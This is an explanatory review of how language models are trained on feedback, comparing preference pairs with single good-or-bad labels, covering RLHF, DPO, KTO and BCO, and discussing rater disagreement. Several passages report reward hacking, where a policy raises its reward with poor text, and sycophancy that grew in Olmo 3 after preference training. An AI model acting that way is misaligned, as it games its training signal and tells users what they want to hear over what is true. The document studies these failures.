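# Whether Alignment Feedback Must Come from Preference Datasets or Can Come from Any Signal of Desirability

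## Forms and sources of feedback for training language models

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on judgements of the answers it gives. Most of these judgements are comparisons, in which a judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Good comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, whereas chat products constantly record thumbs-up clicks, edits and complaints, and any developer can list answers that the assistant should or should not give. Researchers disagree about whether such feedback can replace comparisons.

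### From pretrained model to assistant

Training starts by teaching the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. In supervised finetuning, developers collect requests with suitable answers and train the model to predict the answers. The finetuned model then replies that the capital is Paris.

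This kind of imitation needs a good answer for every request and makes no use of bad ones. Lambert notes that both people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A further stage of training therefore uses judgements of answers.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method from which most later ones derive. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts (the texts a model responds to) for supervised finetuning. For a set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. A second model learned to predict these rankings. OpenAI then trained the assistant to produce answers that the second model scored highly, using 31,000 prompts without human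 labels. The contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to the full-size GPT-3.

Newer training pipelines have more stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that went through supervised finetuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward. In the last stage, the reward often comes from a program that checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right. No program can check a letter of condolence or advice about a lease, so the model still has to learn from somebody's judgement for requests like these.

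### The mathematics of preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a judgement of which is better. To learn from pairs, developers need some account of how judgements arise, and most use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a hidden score and treats the judge's choice as a noisy reading of the two scores:

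$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing answers, $\succ$ means "judged better than", and $r(x,y)$ is the hidden score, or reward, of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability that one beats the other. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time; a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged. Comparisons can therefore rank the answers to a prompt without establishing whether any of them is good, since the winner may be the less wrong of two wrong answers.

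Nobody can observe $r$, so developers estimate it with a reward model. This is usually a copy of the finetuned language model with a new last layer that outputs one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the adjustable parameters. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset of pairs $D$. The loss is small when the reward model scores winners well above losers. There is a ceiling on how well this can go, because judges disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had trained them 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time.

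The next step trains the assistant itself to earn high rewards:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

In this formula, $D$ supplies only the prompts. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, with parameters $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start of this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient $\beta$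 sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

The KL penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. Without the penalty, a policy will find text that scores well but reads badly, such as repeated phrases or sudden switches of language. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. According to Lambert, the penalty remains the usual safeguard when the reward comes from human preferences, but many developers of reasoning models have dropped it because the rewards they use are harder to exploit.

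Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both. They began from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards answers with high reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless, but it depends on the prompt alone. Solving for the reward gives

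$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. That formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Everything left is something a developer can compute. Write $s_\theta$ for the part of the reward that survives, with the policy under training in place of the best one:

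$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

It measures how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference model did. The DPO loss is then the reward model's loss with $s_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

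Each DPO training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that DPO is one of a family of methods, and that replacing its logistic function with a squared or hinge function produces other published methods. Every method in the family uses the same difference between two answers, so none can learn from an answer that has no other answer to be compared with.

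For a single answer, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ stays in the equation, and the developer has to estimate it or assume it away. It acts as a baseline for the prompt, roughly the expected score of an answer (strictly, an average that leans towards the best answers). The developer needs this baseline because a thumbs-up is much more informative on a hard request than on one that almost any answer would satisfy. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) train a second network to estimate it. Programs that check mathematical answers also mark one answer at a time, but the model can attempt the same problem many times, so the developer can compare each mark with the others. That comparison isn't available when a user asks once and gets one answer.

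### Forms of feedback

Suppose a user asks an assistant to shorten an email to a landlord about a broken boiler. The answer comes back brief and polite, but without the date by which the user wants the repair. Feedback on it could reach the developers in several forms, each attached to the request and the answer:

- a preference pair, which adds a second answer that keeps the date and a judgement that the second is better;
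- an unpaired label, in this case the mark "undesirable";
- a score, perhaps 3 on a scale from 1 to 7;
- a written follow-up, such as the user's next message: "You dropped the date";
- recorded behaviour, for instance that the user typed the date back in and then copied the text.

The written message contains the most information about what went wrong, but somebody has to interpret it before a training program can use it. Behaviour is even harder to interpret. Copying the text suggests that the answer was useful, editing it suggests that the answer was faulty, and both are true. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback along nine dimensions. Several matter for the boiler email: whether the judgement is absolute or relative to another answer, whether the person expressed it explicitly, whether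 the system asked for it, and how many values it can take. A thumbs-up that a user volunteers differs from one given on request, because people tend to volunteer feedback only when an answer is very good or very bad.

Developers can convert some forms of feedback into others. They can turn scores into preference pairs by matching the highest-scored answer to a prompt with a lower-scored one, as many did with UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of AI-judged answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) split each preference pair into two separately labeled answers, marking the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. That conversion adds a claim that no judge made, since an answer can lose a close comparison and still be good.

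### Sources of feedback

The judgement can come from paid annotators, developers or users. Annotators have supplied most of the human data behind the leading models, but they are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000. Annotators also judge on someone else's behalf. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their contractors had not written most of the prompts and could misjudge what the user wanted.

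Developers supply judgements when they write or select examples, and also when they set a rule or instruct an AI model to act as judge. Olmo 3's developers used both a rule and an AI judge to create its preference data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), they made 125,000 pairs by taking one answer from a large model and one from a much smaller model of the same family, and labelling the large model's answer as better. An AI judge labelled another 125,000 pairs. No user judged any of these pairs, yet the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically after training on the preference data. Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them, can therefore arise without user feedback.

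In practice form and source tend to travel together. Richemond and colleagues observe that pairs generally come from paid raters, while user logs mostly hold one answer at a time with perhaps a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It is a habit of collection, and every combination in this table is possible:

| | Paid annotators | Developers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | InstructGPT rankings, split into pairs | A large model's answer placed above a small model's | An answer and the user's corrected version of it, taken from a log |
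| Unpaired label | A contractor's yes-or-no mark for invented facts | A medical expert's list of unacceptable answers | A thumbs-down |
| Score | A contractor's 1-to-7 rating of quality | A score from an AI judge that follows the developers' instructions | A star rating after a support chat |
| Written comment | A note attached to a comparison | An expert's explanation of an error | A follow-up message |

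Recorded behaviour is the exception, since nearly all of it comes from users. "Logged outcome" is a wider term for anything a product records after it shows an answer, including clicks and return visits as well as the thumbs, edits and messages in the last column.

### The question and four views of it

The question of whether developers can do without preference data combines two questions, one about the format of feedback and one about its source. The first is whether a model turns out as good when the same people mark single answers as desirable or undesirable instead of choosing between two. The second is whose judgements a model should learn from, with the format held fixed. A laboratory can change either one separately. For example, it could abandon pairs but keep its paid annotators, or keep pairs but build all of them from users' edits.

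Researchers disagree about both the form feedback should take and where it should come from. On form, Ethayarajh and colleagues, who devised the training method KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), hold that labeling an answer good or bad is enough and that such labels are far easier to collect in large numbers. Defenders of preference pairs answer that comparing two answers provides information that labeling each one separately cannot. On source, some researchers want models to learn from users' own conversations and edits, because users know what they were asking for. Critics think user approval is the wrong target, since people often approve of answers that flatter or mislead them.

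## The case that a good-or-bad label is enough

The practical argument for single labels is that companies already have them. Ethayarajh, in *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, gives the example of customer conversations, which any company can sort into desirable (a sale) and undesirable (no sale). But a company has to commission comparisons, for example by paying a professional to read two answers about the state of the Italian economy and decide which is more accurate. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, similarly note that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that users rarely offer more.

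Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO on the assumption that a label might be weaker evidence than a comparison, but that having many more labels could make up for it. This works if the errors in the labels are random. If a label carried a quarter of the information in a comparison, four labels would provide as much information as one comparison, and a busy product probably collects far more than four thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings for every comparison its owner could afford. More labels don't help against an error they all share, as when labels based on sales count pushy answers as good. Ethayarajh and colleagues found in their tests that KTO matched or beat DPO even when both methods learned from the same comparisons, so they looked for reasons other than volume.

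### From gambles to a training loss

KTO takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, illustrate the theory with a gamble that wins 100 dollars with probability 80% and loses 100 dollars with probability 20%. The gamble is worth 60 dollars on average, yet most people would give it up for much less. Prospect theory accounts for this with a value function, which turns an outcome $z$ into the value a person attaches to it:

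$$v(z)=|z-z_0|^{\alpha}\ \text{ for a gain},\qquad v(z)=-\lambda\,|z-z_0|^{\alpha}\ \text{ for a loss}$$

The reference point $z_0$ separates gains from losses. In the gamble it is the money the person has before playing. When $\alpha$ is below 1, each further dollar won or lost matters less than the one before, and when $\lambda$ is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Someone with $\alpha=0.9$ and $\lambda=2$ would swap the gamble for a guaranteed 36 dollars.

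Ethayarajh and colleagues applied this function to text. Their equivalent of money is the implied reward of an answer,

$$h_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is DPO's $s_\theta$ before multiplication by $\beta$. It is 0 if the policy and the reference model give the answer the same probability, and 2 if the policy makes the answer about 7.4 times as likely. Training should move desirable answers above the reference point and undesirable ones below it.

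They also swapped the power curve for the logistic function $\sigma$. The slope of the power curve becomes infinite at the reference point, which is a nuisance for a program that learns by following slopes. The logistic curve has a moderate slope there and still flattens out in both directions, and $\beta$ controls how soon it flattens. Two weights, $\lambda_D$ for desirable answers and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones, take the place of $\lambda$. The value of an answer is then

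$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(h_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-h_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

and the KTO loss is the average shortfall from the highest possible value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, depending on the label.

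The remaining component is the reference point. In DPO, the rejected answer serves as the reference point, because the loss depends on how far the preferred answer's implied reward exceeds the rejected answer's. An unpaired label has no rejected answer, so Ethayarajh and colleagues needed a substitute. They assumed that people judge an answer against everything the model might have written, and set $z_0$ to the average implied reward of the policy's own answers, which is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Suppose a user liked a polite email, and the policy makes that email more likely by becoming more polite in everything it writes. The reference point then rises together with the email's implied reward, so the email's value hardly changes. The loss falls only if the policy learns what was good about this email in particular.

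Calculating that average properly would mean generating new answers at every step, which is slow, so KTO uses a shortcut. Training programs process examples in small batches. For each batch of $m$ examples, the program matches every prompt with the answer to the next prompt, so that a request about a broken boiler might meet a recipe for lentil soup. The average implied reward of these mismatched pairs serves as the estimate, with zero as its minimum:

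$$\hat z_0=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x_i)}\Big),\qquad j=(i \bmod m)+1$$

The matching answers would be a poor guide to the reference point, since developers have often chosen them for being especially good or bad and their implied rewards are extreme. Ethayarajh and colleagues admit that their estimate is biased, but argue that people's reference points are biased too, towards answers they have recently rated. Defenders of comparisons object that all the prompts in a batch share one reference point, however hard they are. The developers of Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, a free implementation, recommend at least four examples per batch because the estimate is poor with fewer.

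Suppose $\beta=0.1$, $z_0=0.5$, both weights are 1, and an answer has an implied reward of 2. The answer is 1.5 above the reference point, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.15. If the label is "desirable", the answer's value is $\sigma(0.15)\approx 0.537$ and its loss is 0.463. If the label is "undesirable", its value is $\sigma(-0.15)\approx 0.463$ and its loss is 0.537. Both values are close to 0.5, the value at the reference point. A desirable answer would need an implied reward about 30 above the reference point to reach a value of 0.95.

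Real logs seldom contain equal numbers of good and bad marks. Imagine a company with 1,000 desirable answers and 10,000 undesirable ones. With equal weights, the undesirable answers would account for ten elevenths of the initial push on the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac{3}{2}$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. If the company keeps $\lambda_U$ at 1, then $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. With $\lambda_D=12$, the answer in the worked example has a loss of about 5.55 if it is desirable and still 0.537 if it is undesirable. Hugging Face gives a narrower range for the ratio, from 1 to 4/3.

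These weights fit the psychology badly, since Kahneman and Tversky found that losses count for more than gains, whereas KTO generally did best with slightly more weight on gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect that this is because most benchmarks depend more on producing good answers than on avoiding bad ones, and they suggest weighting losses more for tasks such as preventing toxic language. They also concede that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people perceive text. Prospect theory therefore explains where the KTO loss function came from but gives little reason to believe it is the right one.

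### Comparisons as one kind of reference point

A more general argument survives without the psychology. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a family of human-aware losses, or HALOs, which have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[a_{x,y}\;v\big(s_\theta(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[s_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big]+C_D$$

In this formula $v$ is any function that never decreases, and $Q$ is a distribution over the answers that serve as the reference point. The number $a_{x,y}$ is negative for good answers and positive for bad ones, and $C_D$ depends only on the data. KTO belongs to this family, with the policy as $Q$. DPO does too, with $\log\sigma$ as $v$ and a $Q$ that puts all its probability on the rejected answer. A comparison is therefore one way to supply a reference point, and a developer who can get one from the model has less reason to collect a second answer.

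A label can even record something that a comparison leaves out. If two answers to the same prompt both get a thumbs-down, for example, the developer learns that both failed, which a comparison wouldn't show. Raising the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change how the answers compare, but Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that it does change how much people value them if people's reference point stays the same.

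The family is broad, and its inventors conclude that no member is best everywhere. Liu and colleagues also found a large difference, unrelated to the form of the feedback, between offline and online training. DPO and KTO usually run offline, on a fixed stock of answers that may come from another model. In online training, the current policy keeps writing new answers, and a person or an automated system judges them. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to follow instructions, and the online versions of the methods they tested won against a leading model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as the offline versions did. This matters for a plan to train on product logs, because the logs are a fixed stock of old answers.

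Liu and colleagues may have found a way round the problem. They modified DPO and KTO by regularly updating the reference model and capping how much any one token's probability ratio can count. With these changes, offline training caught up with online training on the same set of answers. They report that this works only if the reference model already gives the answers fairly high probability. Answers logged from a recent version of the same model would probably meet this condition.

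### Mislabelled answers and divided raters

People click the wrong button, or give a thumbs-down because the news in a correct answer was bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO copes with such mistakes better than DPO does. The size of a KTO training step for one example is proportional to

$$\lambda_y\,\beta\;\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big),\qquad z=h_\theta(x,y)-z_0$$

The product $\sigma(\beta z)(1-\sigma(\beta z))$ is 0.25 when the answer's implied reward equals the reference point, and it shrinks towards zero as the reward becomes extreme in either direction. Suppose somebody accidentally gives a thumbs-up to an insulting answer of 500 tokens, and training has already made each token about 10% less likely. The implied reward is then around −50. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference point of zero, the product is 0.0066, so the mistaken label has less than 3% of its maximum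 effect. DPO takes its largest steps on pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order to their labels, and these often include mislabelled pairs.

Unfortunately, the model also fails to learn from the unlikely answer if it was in fact excellent and the thumbs-up deliberate, because the formula treats this case the same way as a mistaken thumbs-up. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO can underfit for this reason, and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. At $\beta=0.01$, the product for the same answer is 0.235, close to its maximum.

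Raters may also disagree with one another. Say that 60 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, and 40 prefer B. With a share $p$ of raters on A's side, the policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}$$

For $p=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, the first factor on the right is about 58. If the reference model made B 100 times as likely as A, which is not unusual for long answers, B is still about 1.7 times as likely as A under the trained policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues contrast this with splitting the comparisons into labels, which gives A 60 good marks and 40 bad ones, and B 40 good and 60 bad. They prove that with equal weights a KTO update always makes A more likely relative to B.

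How far this counts in KTO's favour is debatable. DPO's result follows from the KL penalty, which lets a strong leaning in the reference model outweigh a weak signal such as a 60 to 40 split. The KTO theorem covers only the direction of an update and doesn't establish where training ends. Siding with the majority is also a choice about fairness, and Ethayarajh and colleagues note that it conflicts with many theories of fairness, including John Rawls's. They expect DPO to do better when comparisons contain little noise and few cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), and KTO when they contain plenty of both.

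### Replacing the comparison with a classifier

Jung and colleagues, who developed their method at the Korean internet company Kakao, justify single labels by connecting them directly to DPO. They treat the language model as a classifier that sorts answers into good and bad. The probability that an answer is good is $\sigma(s_\theta(x,y))$, and the usual loss for such a classifier, binary cross-entropy, is $-\log\sigma(s_\theta)$ for a good answer and $-\log\sigma(-s_\theta)$ for a bad one. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the scores of the winner and loser in a preference pair, their central result is

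$$-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)\;<\;-\log\sigma(s_w)-\log\sigma(-s_l)$$

On the left is the DPO loss and on the right the classifier's loss. The proof is short. Because $-\log\sigma(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, the right-hand side equals

$$\log\big[(1+e^{-s_w})(1+e^{s_l})\big]=\log\big[1+e^{-(s_w-s_l)}+e^{-s_w}+e^{s_l}\big]$$

Alone, the first two terms in the last bracket would give the DPO loss. The other two are always positive, so the classifier's loss is larger, and training the classifier lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. No term in the classifier's loss involves both answers, so a developer can average the loss separately over good and bad answers, without pairing them.

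The classifier's loss can be far above the DPO loss it bounds. If $s_w=3$ and $s_l=1$, the DPO loss is only 0.13, because the good answer scores two points higher. The classifier's loss is 1.36, because the bad answer's positive score makes the classifier label it good. Jung and colleagues fix this by subtracting a constant $\delta$ from every score. With $\delta=2$, the scores become 1 and −1, and the classifier's loss drops to 0.63, while the DPO loss stays the same. The best $\delta$ for a pair is the midpoint of its two scores. Without pairs, Jung and colleagues use the midpoint between the average score of all good answers and that of all bad ones, and update it during training. They call the method Binary Classifier Optimization, or BCO.

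Lowering an upper bound on a loss doesn't always lower the loss itself, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. Separate averages over good and bad answers can also replace paired comparisons only if both kinds of answer come from the same mix of prompts. That condition fails if users give most of their thumbs-up on easy requests.

BCO takes much larger training steps than KTO on surprising labels. For a desirable answer with a score $s_\theta$ of −5, with the reference point and the shift set to zero, BCO's step is about 150 times as large. A developer who trusts the labels would prefer BCO here, while one who expects many accidental clicks might prefer KTO.

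Jung and colleagues also criticise KTO's reference point. The average implied reward for answers the reference model would typically give starts at zero and becomes negative as the policy moves away from the reference model. A sensible midpoint between good and bad answers must fall too, but KTO's estimate can't go below zero. When Jung and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with KTO, the estimate dropped to zero early on. The model also stayed closer to the reference model than models trained with DPO or BCO.

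On datasets of preference pairs, BCO performed about as well as DPO. Jung and colleagues then compared the two on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators scored answers for helpfulness, mostly to prompts from real users. For BCO, they counted a score of 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, which made 39% of the answers good. For DPO, they paired the higher-scored answer to each prompt with the lower-scored one. With GPT-4o as the judge, BCO beat DPO on all four base models. The gains on standard benchmarks were smaller. On Arena-Hard, for example, a Llama model scored 31.4 when trained with BCO and 29.5 when trained with DPO, each with a margin of error of about two points. None of the thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels in these experiments came from users, which Jung and colleagues name as their main limitation.

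Because BCO approximates DPO, its justification depends on the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) removes that dependence. The method assumes that good answers to a prompt follow one distribution, $p^+$, bad answers follow another, $p^-$, and the reference model produces a mixture of the two. Separate samples of good and bad answers are enough to estimate the ratio $p^-/p^+$, which determines how the policy must differ from the reference model to produce only good answers. As the samples grow, the policy converges on $p^+$. A method based on Bradley-Terry has no such guarantee if people choose in some other way.

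According to *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026), from the Japanese company NTT, the estimated ratio often diverges and makes training unstable. It can grow without limit where good answers are very rare. NTT's version instead compares $p^+$ with a mixture of $p^+$ and $p^-$. If the mixture is half and half, this ratio can't exceed 2, and the guarantee of convergence still holds.

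### Only good or only bad examples

Some developers have only one kind of label, such as an expert's list of unacceptable answers. Hugging Face notes that some users have run KTO successfully on only desirable or only undesirable examples, and advises a cautious learning rate when all the examples are undesirable.

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, worked out why bad examples are harder to use alone. They write $p(S\mid x,y)$ for the probability that answer $y$ is a success, and aim for the distribution

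$$\hat q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(S\mid x,y)$$

This is the reference model's distribution with more weight on the answers likely to succeed. With only good examples, moving the policy towards $\hat q$ amounts to imitating them, as in supervised finetuning. For bad examples, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace $p(S\mid x,y)$ with one minus the probability of failure. The target is now the reference model's distribution with the failures taken out. When they rewrite the training objective in these terms, a KL term appears that the version for good examples doesn't need. Their combined objective, to be maximised, is

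$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{D_a}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

where $D_a$ holds the accepted answers, $D_r$ the rejected ones, and $w$ divides the weight between them.

The KL term guides where probability goes when a harmful answer is removed. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 50% of the time, a passable one 30% and a harmful one 20%, and the developer has marked only the harmful one. Removing it and rescaling leaves 62.5% for the good answer and 37.5% for the passable one. Without the KL term, the objective doesn't specify where the freed 20% should go. The policy could put it on gibberish, and could keep improving its score indefinitely by making the harmful answer less likely.

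The experimental results match the derivation. On simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, training on rejected actions alone worked when $\beta$ was above about 1 and could quickly collapse without the KL term. Training on accepted actions alone was insensitive to $\beta$. Bad examples made the most difference in a test on a robot that stacks objects. Imitating all 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them poor, earned a reward of 24. Adding accept labels for part of the recordings raised the reward to 26, adding reject labels raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues caution that they built the dataset in a way that made this effect strong.

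They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on 500,000 prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The top two were labeled accepted and the bottom two rejected. Training on either accepted or rejected answers alone raised the model's reward, and training on both raised it faster. The version trained on both also started reward hacking soonest, and its results against the original model, as judged by GPT-4, dropped partway through training. The reward model was trained on human preference pairs, so the labels still came indirectly from comparisons.

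Much of a rejected answer is usually fine, and training against it can make the model less likely to produce the good parts too. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) addresses this problem for models that adapt to individual users. The method subtracts an estimated "positive bias" from the negative examples, so the model can learn one person's dislikes without becoming less helpful in general.

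## The case that comparisons carry information that labels lack

A thumbs-down on an answer about inheritance tax can mean that the answer was bad, or that the question was hard and the user would have disliked almost any answer. When somebody compares two answers to the same question, its difficulty affects both equally, so it doesn't change which one they prefer. Defenders of preference pairs rely mainly on this point. Collecting more thumbs-down labels doesn't solve the problem, because each one has the same ambiguity.

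### How a pair cancels the difficulty of a prompt

Split the reward into a part that depends only on the prompt and a part that depends on the answer as well:

$$r(x,y)=b(x)+q(x,y)$$

The first part, $b(x)$, is high for requests that are easy to satisfy. It disappears from the difference between two rewards, which is all that the Bradley-Terry model uses:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=q(x,y_w)-q(x,y_l)$$

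For a single label, the simplest comparable assumption is that a user gives a thumbs-up with probability $\sigma(b(x)+q(x,y))$. The term $b(x)$ doesn't cancel here, so a developer who sees one thumbs-up can't tell how much of it is due to the answer rather than the prompt.

In DPO's derivation, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the partition function, cancels for the same reason. Adding 3 to the reward of every answer to a prompt raises this term by exactly 3, so the term includes any effect of the prompt's difficulty that is the same for every answer.

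Suppose users approve of 90% of the answers to prompt A, which is easy, and 20% of the answers to prompt B, which is hard. If an approval counts as 1 and a disapproval as 0, an approval is 0.1 above the average for A and 0.8 above the average for B. A disapproval is 0.9 below the average for A and only 0.2 below the average for B. Raw labels don't capture these differences, because an approval counts as 1 on either prompt and a disapproval as 0.

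The loss can make a good habit look bad. Say that 1,000 users send each prompt, and that the model adds a caveat to some of its answers, mostly on the hard prompt:

| | Answers with a caveat | Approved | Answers without one | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A (easy) | 200 | 94% | 800 | 89% |
| Prompt B (hard) | 800 | 21% | 200 | 16% |
| Both prompts | 1,000 | 36% | 1,000 | 74% |

Caveats raise approval by five points on each prompt, but in the pooled labels they seem to halve it because the model uses them most on prompts where users are hardest to please. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. A model trained on the raw labels might learn to drop its caveats, even though people comparing two answers to the same prompt would choose the one with the caveat slightly more often. Subtracting each prompt's approval rate from its labels also corrects the direction of the effect, after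 which answers with a caveat average +0.016 and answers without one average −0.016.

### Raters with different standards

Raters also apply different standards. One person gives a thumbs-up to any usable answer and another only to excellent ones, and the same person may become more lenient after reading ten bad answers in a row. If rater $u$ approves of an answer when its reward exceeds a personal threshold $t_u$, that threshold affects every label the rater gives. The threshold cancels in a comparison, as $b(x)$ does, provided that one person judges both answers at once.

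There is little good evidence on how much thresholds matter. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had 13 crowdworkers rate 1,000 answers one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7, while another 13 compared the same answers in 500 pairs. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer in each pair as the preferred one. The two sets of judgements conflicted on 59% of the pairs, mostly because one set had a tie where the other did not. They favoured opposite answers in 14% of pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where neither gave a tie.

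Part of the conflict between ratings and comparisons is ordinary disagreement between people, since different workers did each task. Even on the comparisons alone, a fourth worker matched the verdict of the other three only 63% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, provides a cleaner test because Bansal and colleagues used it for both tasks, on 42,000 pairs. Its ratings conflicted with its comparisons on 58% of the pairs. On 9% of all pairs, its ratings favored one response and its comparisons favored the other. These reversals made up 38% of the pairs where neither method gave a tie.

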